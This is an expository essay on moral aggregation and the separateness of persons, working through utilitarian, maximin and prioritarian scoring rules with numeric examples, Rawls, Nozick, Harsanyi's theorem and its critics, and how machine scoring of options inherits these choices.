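# Moral aggregation and the worth of individuals in utilitarian reasoning about AI decisions

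## How a moral score is computed and what a total leaves out

Moral aggregation means combining gains and losses to different people into one overall verdict on an option. Governments do it when they set speed limits, since a lower limit saves some lives but makes many drivers' trips a few minutes longer. Hospitals do it when they decide which treatments to buy. The best-known theory of aggregation is utilitarianism, the view that we should always promote overall well-being. Jeremy Bentham presented it in the late eighteenth century as a kind of moral arithmetic. A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses to everyone an option affects, counts everyone's interests equally, and prefers the option with the largest total.

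Software now does calculations of the same sort. A program that ranks patients for a scarce organ has to combine effects on many people into one ordering, and so does a language model asked to choose between two rescue plans. Critics of adding object that a good total can hide a grave harm to one person. They also object that adding treats separate people as if they were parts of one person, whose gains in one place make up for losses in another. Philosophers call this second objection the separateness of persons. Both objections are about the calculation, so this section explains it first.

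### Three claims inside utilitarianism

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) treat utilitarianism as a combination of three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that people should choose actions by the states of affairs that result. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare in it, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person (economists usually call this "utility"). Sum-ranking is the claim that the better of two states is the one with more total welfare.

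A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who judges by consequences, counts only welfare, and ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares accepts the first two but not the third. In his lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) likewise treats ranking by the sum of welfare and ranking by the position of the worst-off as two special cases of welfarism. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* lists a fourth element, impartiality, meaning that a given amount of welfare is equally valuable no matter whose it is. An unweighted sum is already impartial, but impartiality needs separate mention because welfare could also be added with weights, for instance by counting one's own children double.

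The division matters because many complaints about utilitarian scoring have nothing to do with adding. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. If strength of desire is the only measure, his wish to interfere with her reading counts for more than his wish about his own. The problem seems to come from welfarism, which puts both desires on the same scale, rather than from the addition. In a similar case from Sen, a woman who does the same job as the men beside her has a claim to the same pay because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would leave her worse off than they are. Welfare numbers leave out that fact, so no method of combining them can take it into account.

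### From a list of options to one number

A machine that scores options morally has to get through five steps.

1. List the options. Nothing left off the list can win.
2. Predict what follows from each one. Where the outcome is uncertain, the usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first is worth 100 expected lives and the second 75.
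3. Give each affected person a number for how they fare. A crude Benthamite version multiplies how intense a pleasure or pain is by how long it lasts.
4. Combine the numbers into a score.
5. Choose the option with the highest score.

Every step but the last involves moral choices, including step 4. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing a rule for combining is a normative decision rather than a technical detail.

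Some common engineering methods tend towards part of utilitarianism without anyone having chosen it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that attaching rewards to the outcomes of actions fits naturally with consequentialism. But using rewards doesn't commit a designer to utilitarianism's other two claims. A reward can track profit or page views as easily as anyone's welfare, and a designer who does use welfare can combine the figures by some rule other than a sum.

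*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a framework for comparing ethical theories by how much computing they require, gives the whole utilitarian formula. It starts with a network of people or other entities. Welfare at any moment is the sum of one term for each entity and one term for each pair of entities that affect each other. The value of a course of action is the sum of these totals over all future time, with later moments discounted. In symbols, this is Σ γᵗU(s(t)), where U is the welfare total, s(t) is the state of the network at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

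Utilitarians mostly advise against running the five steps before every decision. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how one decides what to do. A golfer, for example, doesn't solve equations before a shot, even though physics governs the ball's flight. According to the chapter, nobody is known to have defended using the sum as both criterion and procedure, because constant calculation is slow and error-prone. A scoring machine uses it as both. Slowness is much less of a problem for a computer, but its predictions can still be bad, which is just as serious a problem as it is for a person. A convinced utilitarian could therefore have good reasons to object to a utilitarian machine.

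### One choice under four rules

In this example, 101 people each start at welfare 100. Option A raises welfare by 1 for each of 100 people and lowers it by 60 for the remaining person. Option B changes nothing. Option C raises everyone's welfare by 0.3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final welfare | 100 people at 101, one at 40 | all at 100 | all at 100.3 |
| Change in total | +40 | 0 | +30.3 |
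| Total | 10,140 | 10,100 | 10,130.3 |
| Average | about 100.40 | 100 | 100.3 |
| Lowest | 40 | 100 | 100.3 |
| Sum of square roots | about 1011.31 | 1010 | about 1011.51 |

If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the final welfare levels of n people, the utilitarian score is their sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Option A changes this total by 100 × 1 − 60 = 40, C by 101 × 0.3 = 30.3, and B by zero, so A ranks first. Dividing the total by n gives the average, which ranks the options in the same order because each has 101 people.

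The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst-off person fares best, so each option's score is its smallest u. The order becomes C, B, A. Adding more people who gain would not change A's place. If a million people gained 1 and one person lost 60, A would still score 40.

The last row shows prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's welfare, then adds the results. The square root is a convenient choice from a family that *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), a survey of rules for ranking distributions of welfare, describes along with the sum and maximin. A's score is 100 × √101 + √40, or roughly 1011.31. C scores highest, by a fifth of a point. But A still beats B, so under this rule taking 60 from one person to give 1 each to a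 hundred others remains better than leaving everybody alone.

If we add up square roots, the person who falls from 100 to 40 loses about 3.68 and each winner gains about 0.05, so it takes 74 winners to outweigh the loss. That is about a fifth more than the 61 needed under the plain sum.

Stronger weightings further raise the number of winners needed. Blackorby and Bossert also describe scores of the form −Σe^(−γu), where γ here sets how much extra weight low welfare gets. As γ approaches zero the ranking becomes the utilitarian one, and as γ grows it approaches maximin. When γ is 0.02, it takes 118 winners to outweigh the harm in A, so a hundred are too few and B ranks above A. But for any fixed γ, some number of winners would be enough. Prioritarianism in these forms is therefore still full aggregation, the view that enough small benefits to many people can always outweigh a large harm to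 one.

Maximin avoids that problem, but it can reject a much larger total gain. Suppose a fourth option, D, gives 100 people a gain of 50 each and the last person nothing. The lowest welfare under D is 100, the same as if nothing had happened, so maximin ranks C above D, even though C gives only 0.3 apiece and D gives a total gain of 5,000. Leximin adds a tie-break to maximin. If the worst-off fare equally well, it compares the second worst-off, and so on up. It would rank D above B but still below C. Sen makes the same criticism of leximin, that it ignores both "how much" and "how many". For two people, it ranks welfare levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 10 and 1, just as it ranks 3 and 2 above 4 and 1.

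Sen reports a proof that we cannot fix the second indifference without touching the first by giving the worse-off person priority only in contests with exactly one better-off person. Given two standard consistency conditions, this modest version of the priority logically implies the full one.

### What the welfare numbers have to mean

All of this assumes that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. If it could not, the choice of unit for each person would be arbitrary, and an analyst could record the harmed person's welfare in units half the size. That person would then start at 200 and lose 120, and A's total change would drop from +40 to −20. A would fall from first place to last, even though its effects on everyone would be the same.

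Blackorby and Bossert present a version of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Sen extended. It shows that, without comparisons between people, no ranking can both treat people impartially and count a gain to everyone as an improvement. Rejecting addition does not avoid this problem, since maximin also has to compare people.

The rules need different comparisons. Maximin requires only knowing who is worse off than whom. The sum requires comparing the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. The square-root score also requires a real zero, a level of welfare that counts as nothing. Subtracting 40 from every figure in the example means that everyone starts at 60 and the harmed person ends at 0. Both totals fall by the same amount, so the utilitarian order doesn't change. But the square-root scores become about 781.0 for A and 782.3 for B, which reverses their order.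 If 900 is added to every original figure instead, A stays first. A designer who takes square roots to protect the badly off therefore needs to explain what zero welfare is, because the ranking can depend on it.

One of the better arguments for the sum assumes that levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people but that the zero point is arbitrary, as it is with temperature in Celsius. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more people, a short list of conditions then rules out almost everything except the sum and leximin. The conditions are impartiality, counting a gain to anyone as an improvement if nobody loses, ignoring people whom the choice does not affect, and a mild ban on preferring inequality. If the last condition is replaced with continuity, which requires that tiny changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking, only the sum is left. Each condition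 looks harmless on its own. A prioritarian's best reply is to deny that the zero is arbitrary, while a defender of leximin has to reject continuity. A critic who thinks welfare is the wrong thing to measure can ignore the theorem.

### What adding throws away

Sen and Williams describe utilitarian scoring as losing information in stages. Welfarism reduces all information about n people to n welfare numbers. Sum-ranking adds these into a single total, which loses who is who, the fact that they are different people, and how welfare is distributed among them. Consequentialism then judges actions using the same limited information, so it no longer matters who did what to whom. Sen and Williams write that people figure in the result much as individual petrol tanks figure in statistics of national petrol consumption.

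A's total in the example would still be 10,140 if one person gained 40 and the rest gained nothing, if 100 people lost 1 each and one gained 140, or if all 101 gained about 0.4. The sum ranks these four outcomes as equal. A's net gain is also the same whether the person who loses 60 began at 100 or at 70, because the starting points cancel out. Prioritarian and maximin scores depend on where individuals end up, so they keep some of the information the sum discards.

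A's total also stays the same if the loss of 60 falls on a different one of the 101 people. Blackorby and Bossert call this property anonymity. Maximin and the square-root score have it too, so it is hard to count as a defect of adding in particular. People generally want a scoring rule to have this property because it prevents a programmer from favouring a relative.

An average is no help. Dividing by the number of people "obviously does not restore the lost information", Sen and Williams remark in a footnote. It can mislead more than a total does, because it sounds like a description of somebody. Under A the average person is at about 100.4, a level at which nobody in the example actually lives. (Totals and averages can rank options differently when the options differ in how many people exist, but here they do not.)

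The standard utilitarian reply is that indifference to the spread matters little in practice, because the sum favours equality indirectly. If an extra pound does less for a person the more he already has, and if everyone turns money into welfare in the same way, then dividing a fixed amount of money equally gives the largest total. Sen accepts the derivation and calls the result "egalitarianism by serendipity", but people differ in how they turn money into welfare. His counterexample is a disabled man who gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximizing the total gives the disabled man less money, even though he would be worse off with an equal share. For example, if the wizard's welfare is the square root of his income and the disabled man's is half the square root of his, the largest total from 100 units of income comes from giving the wizard 80 and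 the disabled man 20. Their welfare levels are then about 8.9 and 2.2, compared with 7.1 and 3.5 under an equal split.

Disabled people do not always gain less from an extra pound than others do, and when they gain more, maximizing the sum directs money to them. Sen claims only that the rule does not guarantee this outcome. That seems right, so whether a scoring system based on such a sum protects badly off people depends on how much good its model estimates that help would do them.

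### Concealed, outweighed and uncounted harm

When people object that a total hides a harm, they can mean three quite different things.

The harm may be concealed in the sense that the score does not show it. A manager who hears only that A scored 40 and C scored 30.3 cannot know that A leaves somebody 60 points worse off. Adding has this problem, but so does almost any single-figure summary, including the prioritarian score of 1011.31. Maximin's score of 40 at least indicates that somebody ends up badly off, though not how many people do or how far they fell. Publishing the individual figures next to the score fixes the problem without changing the ranking, so the fault lies more in reporting a single number than in adding as a moral rule.

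Averaging can also happen early, however. Suppose the system predicts one average figure for a whole district instead of a figure for each resident. A then looks like a gain of about 0.4 for everyone and C like a gain of 0.3, so even a maximin rule picks A. Using a more protective rule at step 4 doesn't help, because the averaging has already removed the differences between residents.

The harm may also be outweighed. In this case everyone involved has seen the loss of 60, and A still comes first because the gains add up to 100, so publishing more detail will not help. Adding up the figures is meant to let gains outweigh losses, and the real moral dispute about aggregation is whether that is a fault. *Types of Utilitarianism* openly accepts that preventing some number of mild headaches, perhaps an enormous one, would be worthwhile even if it meant losing a life. In support, the chapter observes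 that most people already tolerate speed limits that save drivers time but result in more deaths. The comparison has some force but is imperfect, because the drivers who benefit from a faster road also risk dying on it, while the person who loses 60 under A gets nothing in return.

Finally, the harm may be uncounted because nobody measured it. If the harmed person is left off the list in the example, the machine has figures only for the other 100. A gives each of them 101, C gives each 100.3 and B leaves each at 100, so A scores highest on the sum, the average, maximin and the square-root score. Adding is not at fault here, because no way of combining numbers can make up for a missing one. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on systems that combine people's ethical views, separates whose views to include (standing) and how to identify them (measurement)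 from how to combine them. The same division works for welfare, where uncounted harm is a problem of standing or measurement. So are wrongs that no welfare scale registers, such as the unequal wage.

People can also go uncounted because the prediction stops too soon. Kanwal and colleagues invent a case of content moderation with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector too. Sanctions calm the network at first, but they also cause resentment, which spreads and is slow to fade. Scores are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement, so closer to zero is better. Sanctioning all three scores better than sanctioning only the extremists over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297), but worse over ten steps (−0.715 against −0.581) and over an unlimited future (−0.955 against −0.634).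 The welfare formula was correct throughout, but the short-sighted planner picked the worse option because its prediction ended before the backlash arrived.

The numbers are made up, so they show how such a mistake can happen, not how often it does. The same example contains a second mistake that looking further ahead cannot fix. If the system groups the two extremists and the connector as one unit, it has to treat all three alike and cannot sanction only the extremists.

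## The charge that utilitarianism treats many people as one

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) writes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought that utilitarians lump everybody together in the foundations of their theory. A moderation program that lumps three users together has a simpler fault, which its designer can fix by listing them separately. Philosophers have quoted Rawls's line ever since, and they still disagree about what the charge is.

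### Rawls's argument, step by step

Rawls reconstructs the route to utilitarianism that he finds most natural. It goes roughly like this:

1. When a choice affects nobody else, a person may rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later.
2. A person's good consists of satisfactions at different moments of a life. A society's good consists, in much the same way, of the satisfactions of its different members.
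3. So a society may set one member's loss against another member's larger gain, just as a person sets this year's loss against next year's gain.
4. The right social arrangements are therefore the ones with the greatest net balance of satisfaction.

Option A in the earlier example took 60 points of welfare from one person and gave 1 point to each of a hundred others. Suppose instead that one week of a person's life goes worse by 60 points and a hundred other weeks each go better by 1. Accepting the bad week looks like ordinary prudence. Rawls accepts this reasoning within a single life but objects to step 2, which applies the same arithmetic to 101 different people.

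Rawls also explains why the step is tempting. Utilitarian writers have often asked what an impartial and perfectly sympathetic spectator would approve of. This spectator feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and arranges them into one system, weighting each by its strength. A lawmaker then has one set of desires to satisfy with limited means, much like a business owner deciding what to produce. According to Rawls, this act of imagination fuses many persons into one.

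Rawls then adds a premise of his own, that the correct principle for regulating a thing depends on its nature. Human societies consist of distinct people with separate aims, so we shouldn't expect the principle that suits one person to suit a society. This is a better argument than the famous line, because it doesn't assume that any utilitarian imagined society as one giant person. But it is less complete, because many principles respond in some way to the fact that people are distinct, and we need a reason to pick one. Rawls picks the principles that people would agree to if they each cared about their own aims but didn't know which person in society they were.

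### Nozick and side constraints

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, began from the same comparison in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and they save money for old age. Nozick argues that we cannot likewise require some people to make sacrifices that benefit others more, because there are only individual people and no social entity that undergoes the sacrifice for its own good. The person who makes the sacrifice "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

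Nozick concludes from this that rights should be side constraints on action. A side constraint forbids an act whatever its effect on the total of rights violations, and leaves people to pursue their goals with the acts that remain. Someone who cares about rights could instead make it a goal to keep that total, weighted by seriousness, as low as possible, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". This would let an official punish a man she knows to be innocent if it would calm a mob that is about to kill and burn its way through part of a town, because the mob would violate more rights than she would.

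The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a simpler case. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B, who threatens nobody. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B, even though this means three killings instead of one.

In a machine that scores options, a goal of fewer violations is one more term in the score, while a side constraint rules out options before scoring. Nozick noticed that a score could imitate a constraint by giving infinite negative weight to the agent's own violations and ordinary weight to everyone else's, but he regarded this as a gimmick. He left open whether constraints should give way to prevent a catastrophe.

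Many people find it paradoxical to refuse to kill one person when refusing means that three will be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the paradox to the assumptions that killing is wrong because its results are bad and that this badness adds up across victims. Nozick rejected both assumptions before introducing constraints, so he isn't contradicting himself. But a utilitarian who accepts them has not yet been given a reason to give them up.

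Rawls and Nozick, two of the best-known defenders of the idea that people are distinct, also draw opposite conclusions from it. Rawls thinks that respect for distinct persons supports arranging the economy for the benefit of the worst-off, while Nozick thinks that it forbids taking from some people to help others at all. Settling their disagreement therefore requires some further moral claim, and there are at least three candidates.

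### Do utilitarians need to merge anyone?

On one reading, the charge is that utilitarians justify adding up everyone's welfare only by pretending that society is one big person, and that they have no argument otherwise.

Rawls concedes that extending the reasoning of one person to society is not the only way to arrive at utilitarianism. The British philosopher R. M. Hare described a different way in a 1985 reply to another critic. He argued that being concerned for someone means seeking that person's good, so having equal concern for all means seeking everyone's good equally, giving "equal weight to the equal interests of everybody". Hare thought that this led directly to Bentham's formula. He agreed that the result treats other people's interests as a prudent person treats his own, but he denied that this requires forgetting that they are different people.

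The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilitarians may also start from the general thought that it is rational to keep net costs as low as possible, whoever bears them, and treat prudence as the special case in which only one person is involved. They then do not extend a principle from one life to many, so the objection to that extension does not apply. The encyclopedia concludes that both Rawls and Nozick made things too easy for themselves. A passage in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection of essays on Nozick's book, more bluntly calls the social entity a "silly idea". On its account, trade-offs between people require only the common belief that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm.

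These replies succeed against the claim about derivation, but Hare's positive argument is weaker than he made it sound. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, can also profess equal concern, because the extra weight doesn't depend on who the worse-off person is. Hare needs the stronger idea that equal gains count equally however badly off their recipients are, and a critic can care equally about everyone without accepting that. So utilitarians don't have to merge people, but they still need an argument for adding up gains across them.

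### The missing repayment

Nozick's remark about an "overbalancing good" suggests a claim about compensation. The person who sits in the dentist's chair gets the benefit later, but the person who loses 60 under option A is never compensated, because the benefit goes to other people.

The sum indeed does not depend on how welfare is distributed. Suppose that welfare could be transferred between people, and that each of the hundred winners under option A gave 0.6 to the loser. The loser would be back at 100 and everyone else would be at 100.4. The total would be 10,140, the same as before the transfer, so a planner who looks only at the total has no reason to arrange it.

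It is much harder to turn this into a reason against ever imposing an uncompensated loss. The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two things people might mean when they say that one burden outweighs another. They might mean that it is greater or that we ought to relieve it first. Neither meaning implies that relieving it compensates the person who bears the other. If one person is about to be beheaded and another is about to get a paper cut, we should save the first, even though doing so does nothing for the second.

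Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, turns the point against Rawls's own theory, which often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. Rawls holds that, once equal liberties and fair opportunity are secure, social and economic policy should maximise the long-term expectations of the least advantaged. Suppose a tax lowers a rich person's position from 100 to 80 and raises a poor person's from 20 to 25, and no other policy does more for the poor person. Rawls's principle favours the tax, even though the total falls by 15 and the rich person gets nothing back.

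Rawls can answer that if everyone would have agreed to the principle before knowing their place in society, the rich person was never entitled to the other 20 points, so she has sacrificed nothing that was rightfully hers. But on this answer, utilitarian sacrifices are wrong because they take what someone has a claim to, not because the person isn't repaid. We then need a theory of claims to say when a sacrifice does this.

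Nozick can refuse the tax, which makes him more consistent here, but his position has its own problems. If people have a right only against net losses, then anyone may cross their boundaries as long as he compensates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Nozick accepting something like this in one chapter and insisting on consent in others. Compensation can make up for a loss of welfare, but it doesn't cancel the wrong of using someone who never agreed. The encyclopedia also points out a gap in his argument. Even if another person's gain gives me no reason to accept a loss, it doesn't follow that whoever imposes the loss wrongs me, and Nozick gives little argument for that further claim.

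Norcross (2008) makes a similar division in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, a utilitarian reply to the whole objection. He splits the objection into a refusal to add harms when judging how good or bad a state of affairs is, and a refusal to let such totals decide what a person may do. He considers the first untenable. The second, he argues, depends on distinctions that almost all consequentialists reject, such as the one between killing and letting die.

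Norcross discusses two cases by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In one, rescuers can save either five people who are drowning or one person drowning somewhere else. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In both cases, one person dies so that five may live, and that person gets no compensation. Someone who approves of the first rescue but condemns the second must therefore be objecting to the killing, not to the missing compensation or to counting five lives as more than one.

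Norcross concludes that the separateness of persons poses no special threat to consequentialism. That is correct, but it should not reassure utilitarians much. Consequentialists reject the distinction between killing and letting die, but their rejection is no evidence that the distinction is unimportant. A critic who accepts the distinction can still hold Nozick's full constraint, just without claiming to derive it from the separateness of persons.

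### Who gets what

The remaining way to read the charge is as a claim about distribution. Rawls objects that in utilitarianism, the way satisfactions are spread among people matters only indirectly, just as it does when one person spreads satisfactions over time. If people are distinct, the objection goes, the spread ought to matter in itself.

This is a fair criticism of the unweighted sum, but not of adding itself. In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) argues that a view which adds benefits while giving priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. In a later essay, he argues more generally that the objection does not apply to any form of consequentialism that values a just distribution for its own sake. Brink also thinks that the separateness of persons raises questions about when to aggregate without answering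 them, and he defends aggregation in only some cases.

Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, goes through the various things critics have meant by the phrase and argues that none of them can serve as a ground for rejecting aggregation. One of his examples is a rule for two people with welfare levels w₁ and w₂:

½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|

The rule takes the average and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Levels of 10 and 2 score 6 − 2 = 4, while levels of 5 and 5 score 5, so the equal outcome ranks higher despite its smaller total. The formula is equivalent to three quarters of the lower level plus one quarter of the higher. The worse-off person therefore counts three times as much as the better-off person, but the rule still combines gains and losses to both into a single score.

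Hirose uses "aggregation" to cover many rules besides adding up gains and losses, so a critic could accept everything he says and still reject utilitarianism. But the critic can't conclude, just because people are distinct, that their gains and losses should never be combined.

Some critics want that stronger result. The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed looking at each outcome from each person's point of view and choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. This gives absolute priority to the worst-off, regardless of how many people are affected. Steuwer's doctoral thesis, *One by one*, likewise holds that respect for separate persons means considering each person's point of view separately, and is sceptical of aggregation.

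We can grant that each person's point of view deserves separate attention and still wonder why five people shouldn't get more weight than one. *Separate people have independent value*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, even claims that only aggregationists fully respect the separateness of persons. It argues that if five people being tortured to death is not five times as bad as one, some of the five are not being fully counted. That essay and Steuwer's thesis both claim to take each individual seriously. They disagree about whether the number of people matters, and appealing to the "separateness of persons" does little to resolve that disagreement.

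Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, complains that the usual readings of the charge attack only parts of the theory that a consequentialist can amend, for instance by adding a weight for the badly off. She instead looks for the fault in how consequentialism determines what to do. This seems more promising for a critic, because Hirose's rule and Brink's priority for the worse off both change how outcomes are scored, and no such change, short of the gimmick Nozick dismissed, will reproduce a side constraint.

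### Harsanyi's theorem

If utilitarians owe an argument for adding that doesn't begin by merging people, the best-known one comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each individual has rational preferences between risky prospects.
2. Society, or a planner acting for it, also has rational preferences between risky prospects.
3. If some individuals prefer one prospect to another and nobody has the opposite preference, society prefers it too. If everyone is indifferent, so is society. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

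"Rational" here means obeying the axioms of expected utility theory. The person's preferences must cover every pair of prospects, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. No outcome may be so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If they prefer one prospect to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third must not reverse the preference. We can then give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

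Harsanyi proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, possibly plus a constant. The proof starts from the Pareto condition, which implies that two prospects have the same social value if they give everyone the same expected utilities. Social value is therefore some function F of the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes with utility lists u and v, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities in u and v. Society's value for the toss is halfway between F(u) and F(v), because society also maximizes expected utility. So F(½u + ½v) = ½F(u) + ½F(v), and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. F therefore has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

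Rules other than adding up utilities can override a preference that everyone shares, as an example with two people shows. A coin toss will give one of them a utility of 4 and the other 0, while the alternative gives each 1.5 for certain. Both prefer the toss, since each expects 2 from it. A planner who scores outcomes by their worst-off member values both results of the toss at 0 and the certain outcome at 1.5. A planner who adds the square roots of utilities gives the toss 2 and the certain outcome about 2.45. Either planner would overrule both people for the sake of an equality that neither wants if it means a lower expected utility. A planner who adds the utilities themselves gives the toss 4 and the certain outcome 3, and so chooses the toss, as both people prefer.

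This argument doesn't use a sympathetic spectator. Individuals keep their own preferences, and society's preferences must follow theirs whenever they agree. A Rawlsian might question premise 2, since it requires society to choose under risk as a rational individual does, which at least resembles the extension Rawls attacked. But any official who decides between risky policies needs a consistent way of doing so, and requiring consistency is a much weaker demand than requiring the official to feel everyone's desires at once.

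The weights may be unequal, because the Pareto condition only requires them to be positive. A planner who counts her own child double still satisfies all three premises. Hirose explains in a note that Harsanyi had a second theorem that makes the weights equal. In it, people don't know who they are and think they have an equal chance of being anyone, so each person's utility gets a weight of 1/n. Rawls used a similar device but refused to attach probabilities to it. Hirose thinks Harsanyi's version respects the separateness of persons, because it is based on what someone would prefer from each person's point of view rather than on which state of affairs contains more good.

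*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) later derived the sum from weaker assumptions. It replaces the full apparatus of expected utility with dominance principles, which apply when one option is at least as good as another in every respect under comparison. The social principle compares options under each way the uncertainty might turn out. The individual principle compares people's chances of doing well, and it covers only lives that are certain to exist. Together with some other axioms, these principles imply a theory that adds up welfare and maximizes its expected total. The proof doesn't assume that individuals have preference orderings.

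### The coin toss and the meaning of utility

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked premise 2. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, and there is one indivisible dose. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. If it is equally good for either of them to have it, a planner who obeys the axioms has to be indifferent between these options, because both are certain to leave one person treated and one untreated. Diamond thought the toss was plainly better, since it gives Bob a chance.

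A defender of Harsanyi can say that once the coin has landed for Ann, the world looks just as it would have if we had handed her the dose, so if the coin was worth tossing before, it should be worth tossing again now. Most people would answer that Bob has already had his chance, which suggests that a full description of the outcome should record how the dose was allocated. "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because we picked her" then count as different outcomes, and we can prefer one to the other without violating the axioms. But if fairness of this sort is included in the description without affecting how well anyone's life goes, the planner cares about something besides individual welfare, and the theorem no longer supports a theory that counts welfare alone.

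Weakening the axioms doesn't solve the problem. If we care only about who ends up with what, the outcome of the toss is exactly as good as Ann's having the dose, whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore has to reject the dominance principle for society as well.

Amartya Sen raised the other main objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. They accept Harsanyi's proof but question whether it is about welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that we construct to represent choices under risk, and the three premises don't connect the two.

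Suppose we could measure welfare independently, and everyone were cautious in the same way, indifferent between a guaranteed welfare level of 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. Utilities equal to the square root of welfare represent this attitude, because √25 is 5 and so is the average of √100 and √0. If everyone's utility takes that form and everyone has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of welfare. In the earlier example with 101 people, that sum was the prioritarian score, which ranked option C first, while the plain sum of welfare ranked option A first. Both rankings are consistent with the theorem, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

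Harsanyi's premises yield utilitarianism only if we add another, that the numbers representing a person's choices under risk also measure how much each outcome benefits them. Some people find this natural. Perhaps someone who is indifferent between 25 for certain and the gamble is showing us that going from 25 to 100 does them no more good than going from 0 to 25, and that our supposed independent measure was wrong. Others think that how cautious a person is about risk is separate from how much they benefit. Utilitarians who identify welfare with happiness face a particular difficulty. Harsanyi's premises are attractive largely because accepting them means we defer to what people prefer, and it is less obvious why we should defer to expected amounts of happiness.

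I think the Sen–Weymark objection is more damaging than Diamond's to the claim that the theorem proves utilitarianism. It is less damaging to the claim that someone can reach an additive theory without treating many people as one, because it hardly matters to that claim whether we add up welfare, its square root or something else.

### Living every life in turn

While Harsanyi avoids the merger, some recent writers welcome it. *Aggregative principles of social justice*, the first post in a series on the forum LessWrong, sets out a principle called Live Every Life Once, which says that a planner should choose as if she will live the life of every person, past, present and future, one after another. The post takes the idea from the philosopher William MacAskill, though commenters trace it to C. I. Lewis. MacAskill hopes that such a planner would not, for example, release pollution that harms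 people thousands of years from now, because she expects to be those people eventually.

If a social outcome gives n people the lives p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the planner treats it as she would treat the single long life p₁ ▹ p₂ ▹ … ▹ pₙ, where ▹ means "followed by". The post compares this with Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments. Harsanyi's planner will live one life, chosen by lottery. Rawls's planner will also live only one, but has no probabilities for which life it will be. Under Live Every Life Once, the planner has no uncertainty about who she will be because she will live everyone's life.

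This adopts step 2 of Rawls's reconstruction as a method. The planner imagines society as one life, so society's good becomes the good of that life. This also answers Nozick in a way, since whoever bears a burden now will enjoy the benefits later, when she lives the other people's lives.

The principle leads to the utilitarian sum, in which the order of the lives makes no difference, only if the planner adds up her successive lives without favouring any of them. But people tend to discount the future. *Aggregative principles of social justice* gives a formula in which the value of a later life is multiplied by a factor β for every year that comes before it. The post calls the result a "tyranny of the earlier". If β is 0.99 and lives last 80 years, the second life counts for about 45% as much as the first, and the tenth for less than a tenth of one per cent.

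A later post in the series presents departures from the sum as an advantage. It proposes modelling the planner on how people actually choose, perhaps with a neural network trained on a large set of human decisions, because writing down a utility function for a superintelligent AI is, according to the post, infeasible. Suppose that one person will suffer horrific torture and everyone else will get a tiny benefit. With enough people, the sum favours the torture. The post argues that a human being who expected to live through all of these lives might well refuse, however many slightly improved ones followed. Such a planner would also, according to the post, refuse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, because most people would not commit murder even to improve their own odds of survival.

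As the series acknowledges, a planner modeled on human choices inherits human inconsistency, including circular preferences. It is also doubtful that the reluctance to murder would survive the thought experiment. For someone who expects to live all six lives, pushing the man means shortening one of her own lives to lengthen five others. That is more like having a tooth pulled than killing a stranger, so her ordinary horror of murder may not apply.

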